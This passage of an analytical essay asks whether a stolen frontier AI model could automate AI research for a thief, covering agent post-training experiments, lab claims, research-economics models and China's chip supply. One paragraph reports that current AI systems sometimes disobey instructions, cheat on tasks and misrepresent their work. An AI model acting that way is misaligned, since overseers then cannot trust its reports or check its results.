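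The system worked in four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same training programs. One ran them unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent compared the results and planned the next round. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of separate agents specializing in data, training and evaluation. It failed because small unnoticed changes built up as work passed from one agent to the next, and nobody could tell which change had helped.

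Shi and colleagues argue that larger models make this kind of research much harder. They compare their project with automated research on models of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They estimate that a single training run costs about a thousand times as much, while the supporting systems and the task of dividing a fixed budget among trials each become about a hundred times as demanding. The range of things worth trying grows only about tenfold. These ratios are rough illustrations, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A researcher with a tiny model can repeat a run ten times to rule out luck, but with a large model each repeat takes up the chips needed for another full run.

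The agents had an internal test, and in the later rounds they found changes that raised its score to as much as 0.94 while the contest score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading and started asking for changes that raised the contest score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, which slightly overstates it, because the fixed instructions they had written already required the planning agent to treat the contest score as the authority and to watch the gap between the two. The agent applied this good rule correctly, but the rule worked because Nvidia had supplied an outside score. A thief building a new model would have to find another outside measure.

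Shi and colleagues call the contest score held-out, but their system checked the contest's public leaderboard after every round and used the results to plan, so the model had some chance to fit that score. The ranking is fair because the human contestants could do the same, but the model might score lower on completely new puzzles. Nobody intervened during the campaign, but a person had built and checked the whole starting set-up beforehand, including the data format, the scoring and the cluster configuration.

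The system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights. These runs show that the software can handle a large model, but not that the results were good, because there are no human results at those sizes to compare them with.

### Which parts of the pipeline the agents handled

Put side by side, the experiments show the same division of labour between people and agents, even as the models get larger.

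| Part of the pipeline | PostTrainBench | Athanor | A-Evolve-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Training data | Agents found it | Agents chose it, mostly from a supplied pool | Agents changed a supplied set-up |
| Training programs | Agents wrote them | Agents changed supplied ones | Agents changed supplied ones |
| Evaluation | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
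| Cluster software | Not needed | Supplied | Supplied |
| Weights in the model | Up to 4 billion | 4 billion | 30 billion |
| Chips | 1 | 32 | Clusters of H200s |

Agents built everything themselves only when the job fitted on one chip. In both larger experiments, people provided a working system and the agents improved it. Gao and colleagues come closest to filling the evaluation row, because their agents assembled the scoring for 281 tasks. But those tasks mostly consisted of a few hundred questions from an existing dataset, and are much simpler than the simulated workplaces that developers use to train a model for long engineering jobs.

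All three are forms of continuation. They support the view that a thief with few engineers could have a stolen model adapt itself or improve other existing models, at least after someone had a working set-up. They are much weaker evidence about reproduction, which also requires what the first row of the table describes.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The leading developers use agents on complete pipelines, including pre-training. Evidence about how well this works comes mostly from the companies, and outsiders can't check it.

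Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as evidence that AI systems are on track to automate most of this work within a few years. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the article isn't an independent check on either company.

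The code figure is easier to believe but less informative. Writing code was never the scarcest part of AI research, and a company whose models write code cheaply will probably produce more of it, which raises the models' share of the code even if people still make every important decision. The 26% figure is more relevant to a thief because it covers whole pieces of work. But it depends on ratings of who led each piece, and Anthropic has said that it used its own models to make them. Even if the ratings are accurate, people led most of the other 74% or worked on it closely with the model.

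OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that an agent worked on for four to eight hours.

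That last figure is better evidence about a thief's prospects than the announcement is. When an agent at OpenAI gets stuck, somebody who knows the company's systems can help it. A thief with few experts would have to leave the agent stuck or hope that another copy found the answer. The figure doesn't measure how serious the interventions were. Approving access to a dataset and spotting that the whole approach is wrong are both interventions, but only the second would be hard for a thief to replace.

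All these results also come from agents working inside an established company, with its code, records of earlier experiments and evaluation tools. They show how much a model adds to an existing pipeline. *AI 2027*'s DeepCent would already have such a pipeline when it stole a model, but a government laboratory or criminal group starting from nothing would not.

### Where the agents still fail

Some evidence suggests that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

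Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and stronger models have come out since. The original researchers may also have been strict in judging someone else's answer to their own question. Chan and colleagues mention one success, in which an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Workshops usually accept weaker papers than the main conference, so this success is compatible with the failures.

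How much this weakness matters depends on what the thief wants. Reproducing a training pipeline is mostly repeating what others have done. Good engineering helps a lot with that, and public papers can supply many of the ideas. But a thief who has to find out what the leading developer does differently, or who wants a stronger model than the stolen one, needs to know which experiments are worth running and which results to believe.

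Debugging is a more direct problem. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They don't report what share it fails. Faults in training software are often hard to notice because the run continues and produces a slightly worse model. A developer may be able to spot them by comparing the results with past runs, but someone using an unfamiliar set-up has nothing to compare them with.

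Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A company can catch some of this by having people check the results. A thief who relied on thousands of copies and had few people able to check their work would find it harder to know which reports to trust.

Independent testers can't yet reliably measure how long a task today's models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. It also regards any result above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. Rebuilding a pipeline would take a person months, far longer than anything METR has measured.

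### What no public test covers

Nobody has published an experiment in which agents pre-trained a model of frontier size. The public work on automated pre-training mostly concerns models of about 124 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Shi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which leading agents struggled to reproduce known improvements at that size, even with detailed hints. Models have since become much better at this work, so that result may well be out of date, but no published test at a larger scale has replaced it.

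OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. That is more than 3,000 times as many as Zhou and colleagues gave their agents. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would have about 55 faults a day. Each agent in *Athanor* had one machine with eight chips, and human-written software handled the faults.

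An unfamiliar cluster would add further problems. The thief's chips might be a different make from the developer's, or a mix of several kinds, with slower connections between them. The stolen model would have to adapt or write the software that divides the work among the chips. Some faults would appear only when thousands of chips were running together, so the model could not find them all by practising on a small cluster.

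The agents in all these experiments also trained models far weaker than themselves. Opus 5.5 has much more knowledge than any model with 4 billion weights could learn, and some of the public data it used came from models stronger than the one it was training. A model that tries to train its equal or successor can't rely on a stronger model as a teacher. It also needs graded tasks hard enough to challenge a model as good as itself, and it has to recognise correct answers that it couldn't reliably produce.

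This evidence does not show that a current model would fail. The best score on Rank and colleagues' test roughly quadrupled in about a year, and the agents in *Athanor* found and fixed faults that nobody had prepared them for. A proper trial would take a large cluster away from other work for weeks or months. It would also have to be run without the company's own tools and engineers, since a thief would not have them, and the companies that could afford such a trial have little reason to run it that way.

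## Whether research can speed up without more chips

If a stolen model could do everything an AI researcher does, 10,000 chips could do the work of about 860,000 researchers, compared with the few thousand that leading companies employ. In the earlier budget, those chips produce about 430 billion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that a model uses around 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, give or take a factor of ten. The 860,000 figure also assumes that such a model needs no more compute to run than today's models.

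Economists who study AI disagree about how much faster research would go with so much labour and no more chips. Most of the disagreement is about two quantities, the returns to research effort (r) and the elasticity of substitution (σ).

### Returns to research effort

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define r so that doubling research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

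The usual model comes from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort adds at any one time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

Once models do all the research, E grows with A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, progress slows because improvements get harder to find faster than the extra copies can make up for. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

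The table shows how much this matters if β is 1 and the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for recent gains in training efficiency.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 17 months |

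In the last row, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 19 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

### Why the estimates of r are weak

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying values of λ and β and calculated that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

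The 90% intervals for the three fields are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a design feature called residual connections that came largely from work on computer vision. For research output, they had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that software improved steadily.

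They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field roughly tripled. In natural logarithms these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending,

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate of r is just below the threshold, but it leaves out academic research that OpenAI used for free. Including that research would probably raise r, since academic research has grown more slowly.

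These figures describe research in which labour and compute grew together, which is a more serious problem for anyone short of chips. In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill consider what happens if only labour grows. They attribute two thirds of research output to compute, so they divide every estimate by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows instead of accelerating. Chan and colleagues did not apply this correction to their estimate of a year and a half because, for simplicity, they ignored limits on compute and data.

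### How far labour can replace experiments

Cutting r by three assumes a particular relationship between labour and chips. A more general formula lets that relationship vary:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

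Suppose a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, which makes ρ = −1. With K fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to

Y = 2L ÷ (L + 1).

One unit of labour gives Y = 1. Ten units give 1.82, a hundred give 1.98, and no amount of labour gives more than 2.

Other values of σ give very different results. In each row below, K stays at 1 and research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
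|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually caps research effort, but the cap may be so high that it hardly matters. Tom Davidson makes this point in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He calculates that with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress about 30-fold, a cap that offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a sudden acceleration.

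### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how many more chips per researcher AI companies bought when researchers became more expensive relative to chips. The increase should be large if a company can easily replace researchers with chips, and very small if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

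They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first estimate, K is ordinary chip time and σ is 2.58. At that value, labour can replace compute fairly easily, so it is at least possible for research to speed up without more chips.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so each useful experiment takes more chip time as those runs grow. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding labour without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

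The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose, in an invented example, that the price of chip time halves relative to wages, and a company responds by buying four times as much chip time per researcher. Measured in chip time, that is a strong response, with σ = 2. But if the largest training run also becomes eight times as big, an experiment of that size costs four times as much as before relative to wages. The company can then run only half as many per researcher, so σ measured in experiments is 0.5.

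We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the salaries, and they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Their choice of a third doesn't matter unless the real fraction changed over time. The assumption is especially damaging in the second version, because it means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

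Whitfill and Wu say that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one check, which calculates chip prices differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. In theory, a value below 1 means that compute would cap progress. With equal weights on labour and compute, though, the cap would be more than 300 times the starting level.

One argument is that research could accelerate even if σ is low, because better software lets both experiments and copies of the model run on less compute, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of both. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. But if useful experiments must be a certain fraction of the size of the main run, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the same chips can still perform only the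 same number of them, however efficient the software becomes.

Whether research can speed up without more chips therefore depends mostly on how well researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. They already do this to some extent. If models learned to do it much better than people, they could get more out of each chip, and their labour would replace compute.

### What earlier discoveries needed

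Past innovations give some evidence of how large experiments have to be. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations, all used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

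The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the thief's 10,000 chips could perform in ten seconds. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time, to check that the method worked across a large cluster.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation of this kind would need 10²⁴ FLOP and the typical cluster would have the computing power of about 1,000 H100s. The thief could still do that much computation in about three days.

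These figures understate how much compute research takes, because they leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything closed companies discovered and kept secret. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save compute, and people with fewer chips might have run smaller experiments.

Another difficulty is that a good idea may not look good in a small experiment, because some savings grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that, at small scale, all the innovations tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the pre-transformer design. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, and with one further innovation included, the gain is about 3,360-fold. The paper suggests that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A thief with limited compute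 would probably reject such a method.

This also casts doubt on the estimates of r. Researchers usually calculate software progress by subtracting what larger training runs explain from the total improvement in models. If new methods work mainly because the runs keep growing, those methods would have achieved much less with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make historical estimates of r too high. They also list reasons the estimates might be too low, including that most ignore post-training and that more capable copies may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

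Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of dependence on scale, in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also offer a reply. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because large runs were what they planned. Researchers who expected their chip supply to stay fixed would look for methods that suit small ones, as some academic laboratories already do. The experiments behind the 3,360-fold figure can't rule this out, since they tested only methods that the field had chosen to develop.

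### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether current models improve research enough for progress to speed up without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (proportional gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of software progress) > 1

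They take r as 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data they take the last quantity as 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. A one-point improvement in a model would therefore have to raise research productivity by

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required at least a ninefold gain.

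The real gain was probably smaller than fourfold. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and writing code four times as fast doesn't speed up the whole research process fourfold. But the gain per point seems to be increasing with newer models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

The result also depends heavily on r. The threshold falls from 15% to 13% with Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate of r, 1.2, and to 8% with their highest, 1.9. A true gain of 9% would exceed that 8% threshold. The conclusion that AI companies have not crossed the threshold is therefore fairly weak, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough.

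One experiment suggests that additional AI labour soon stops helping. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. If agents run out of ideas this quickly in general, a thief with a hundred thousand copies of a model might do little better than one with a thousand. But the result comes from one task, the reported curve comes from a single run, and better models would presumably find more improvements.

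Forecasts differ widely too. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rate of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These are different questions, since a model could build its successor without speeding up progress, but the forecasters clearly have different expectations.

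### Data, difficult tasks and waiting

Besides diminishing returns and compute, Chan and colleagues discuss three other things that could slow research. One is data. On current trends, there will be too little internet text after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data where software can check the answers, but biology and many other fields need slower, real-world tests. AI research is one of the easier fields, because an agent can often measure whether a change made training faster.

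Another limit is work that models can't do. If people have to do a tenth of the work on a project, it can go only ten times as fast, even if models do the rest instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models what happens if better software also keeps reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. This makes an acceleration more likely, but the paper leaves out limits on training and experiment compute. Chan and colleagues think that sufficiently fast automation could overcome the remaining tasks, but admit that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

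The last obstacle is the length of training runs. A run can take three months or more, and adding a thousand researchers would not shorten it. More post-training or more efficient methods could avoid some of the wait, but it is unclear how much either would help.

### Many engineers and few chips

None of these studies covers theft, but the formula for research effort can give a rough idea of how a thief would fare. Suppose he has 10,000 chips and 1,000 engineers, and that at the start 1% more engineers would help him as much as 1% more chips. Each copy of the stolen model does the work of one engineer, and according to the earlier budget, all his chips together could run 100,000 copies. The table shows the split of chips between copies and experiments that produces the most research effort, and how that effort compares with what he had before the theft.

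| σ | Best share of chips for running copies | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 1.7 times |
| 0.83 | 31% | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 5 times |
| 2 | 99% | 26 times |

With σ at 0.5, the thief should use most of his chips for experiments. If he used half of them to run copies of the model, he would get slightly less done than before the theft. A better stolen model wouldn't help much. If each copy did the work of ten engineers, his research effort would rise only from 1.7 to 1.9 times its level before the theft. With σ at 2, it would rise from 26 to about 250 times that level.

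The benefit also depends on whether the thief is short of engineers or chips. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free labour adds at most 10% to the research effort of a thief who already has ten times as many engineers per chip as in the example. For a thief with a tenth as many, it can multiply research effort elevenfold. A stolen model would therefore be worth most to a state or company with plenty of chips but too few engineers. China may benefit less, because it has many good engineers and a shortage of advanced chips.

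σ matters much less for the comparison between the thief and the company he stole from. Copies and experiments both run on chips, and the company has the same model. If it has 17 times as many chips, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025 compared with a thief who has 100,000, it can run 17 times as many copies and 17 times as many experiments. Ignoring the human staff on both sides, its research effort is 17 times as great whatever σ is. Its progress may be less than 17 times as fast, because large teams duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for instance, it is only about four times as fast. The company can also spend its income from customers on more chips.

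Copying the leaders' methods would partly make up for a shortage of chips. How much it helps depends on what the thief is trying to build, especially if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the final training run.

A thief trying to reproduce the stolen model has a fixed target, so better methods reduce the compute needed both to match it and to run experiments of the right relative size. If that compute falls threefold in a year, which is near the low end of the earlier estimates, the thief can run three times as many experiments on the same chips. With σ at 0.5, the most he can achieve with unlimited labour then rises from 2 to 6.

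If he wants to keep up with the leaders, he needs to run larger experiments each year, because their training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. After a year, his chips can run only a fifth as many experiments of the relevant size. The most he can achieve then falls from 2 to 0.4, less than half of what his engineers managed before the theft. To avoid this, he would need five times as many chips each year, or a way to learn from much smaller experiments than the leaders use.

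## Where a thief's chips could come from

Almost every chip suitable for training a large model comes from a supply chain run by a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Those countries restrict what the companies may sell to China and several other states. A thief without enough chips therefore has to build a supply chain or gain access to the existing one.

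### The supply chain step by step

The times in this table are rough and assume a supplier that already knows how to do the work.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Older ASML machines, one prototype of its own | 1 to 2 years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | SMIC, several years behind | 2 to 4 years |
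| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Samples and small batches | 1 to 3 years |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Able to do much of it | 1 to 2 years |
| Data centres | Many | Strong | 4 months to 3 years |
| Power | Local utilities | Strong | Months to several years |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. A stolen model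 could help with optical simulations and control software, but the mirrors and the light source would still take years of physical trial and error.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google. Its first factory in Arizona reached volume production more than three years after construction began. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, makes processors that Huawei designs. Copies of a model could raise a factory's yield (the share of its chips that work) by searching measurement data for the causes of defects. But a wafer spends about three months in the factory, so engineers wait that long to see the full effect of a change.

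High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably China's tightest bottleneck in 2026. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States has banned HBM exports to China since December 2024, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, has sent samples of a recent type of HBM to chip designers. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, against about 70% at SK hynix. Going from 25% to 70% would give CXMT 2.8 times as many good parts from the same wafers, so skilled engineering labour might increase output sooner here than at any other step. CXMT still needs new buildings and machines. It planned to finish a plant for stacking HBM by the end of 2026, and expects volume production at its new Shanghai chip factory in 2027.

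Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base. It requires less precision than fabrication, and Chinese companies already do a lot of it.

Data centres can be built quickly. xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about 3,000 times as much, so a shortage of electricity would be unlikely to stop its government. A company or a smaller state could wait years for a grid connection.

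Better software would help a thief most with chips that already exist. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, considers software the main obstacle to using Huawei's Ascend processors, but says this has eased over the past 18 months. DeepSeek has released tools that make the chips easier to program. HiSilicon has an interest in blaming software rather than its hardware. Still, current models are fairly good at tasks like moving training code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and DeepCent gives Agent-2 this task in *AI 2027*.

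### How many chips China has

If the thief were the Chinese state, it would start with a large stock of chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the country's chips by how they were obtained and converts each type into H100 equivalents using advertised speeds for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
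| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate estimate for the same newsletter, based on what Chinese models need to train and to serve customers, gave nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

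The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China a lower share, just over 5%, mostly because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips and counts only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers own. ChinaTalk's count for those categories is about 1.16 million, or 5.8%.

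About 1.8 million of ChinaTalk's total is inside China. A reader of the article cited an official Chinese speech that gave the country's AI computing capacity as 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that equals 1.59 million H100s. If the officials were counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the capacity would equal only half as many H100s.

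Either way, American companies have far more. Five of them own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s.

### Chips made in China

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by Tom's Hardware. All Chinese makers together shipped 1.65 million, or 41% of the domestic market. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an Nvidia H100 and the older 910B as about a third. Nobody has independently tested whether large clusters of these chips reach their advertised speeds.

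Not all Ascend processors were made in China. TSMC unknowingly made a large number of them for a Chinese front company before it cut off the orders in late 2024, so past Ascend output overstates what SMIC can produce.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has admitted that the company can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, ServerNews reports. Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to CNews, which relayed a Reuters report on price rises of 20% to 50% within two months. Inc. Russia reports a 60% rise for the 950DT and says Huawei blamed a component shortage.

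DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which would cost about $6 billion at list price. Huawei advertises the 950DT at roughly half the speed of an H100, so the cluster would match about 80,000 H100s. If it worked as well as an Nvidia cluster, it could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier budget in about six months. That is doubtful, because DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's to run finished models.

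Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and says it will soon be able to link 100,000 chips in one cluster. It expects each generation to roughly double performance. Those plans depend on memory that Huawei may not be able to get.

### Licensed imports and the H200

American rules on chip sales to China have changed almost every year since 2022. Each time, Nvidia designed a chip that barely complied, and the US government later banned it. Chinese buyers got about 116,000 H800s, which calculate as fast as an H100, in the year before October 2023. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is much better for running a model than for training one.

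The H200 is a more capable training chip, with the speed of an H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to export it to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers. The easier policy did not extend to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Licence applications for those sites would still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

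Beijing then held up imports because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several internet companies have received about 10,000 each, which is as many as the thief has in total in the earlier budget.

On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A week earlier, Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of sales to China, had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive.

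The stockpile matters more to a state thief than the end of shipments. If the report is accurate, 600,000 H200s are already on Chinese territory, with more computing power than all the chips China had legally imported before. They could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 24 days. It isn't clear who owns them, but a government that had just stolen a leading model might well decide to use them and delay becoming independent of American chips.

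### Smuggling

Smuggled chips have become a normal part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the number smuggled is 140,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Both estimates come from simulations based on news reports and court cases, and a single case can change them a lot. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000 before it was changed by news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Trade records offer a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof.

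Smuggled chips are expensive. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion. A state can pay that, but Nvidia won't service a smuggled cluster, and keeping a cluster with several faults a day running takes spare parts and people who understand the hardware.

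### Renting abroad

Since 2023, many Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, especially in Malaysia and its neighbours, instead of importing them. This may be China's largest source of compute, but it is also the most uncertain figure in ChinaTalk's count.

Early in 2026, American officials drafted a rule that would have required permission for virtually all exports of AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March, and an official told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that it had only been a draft.

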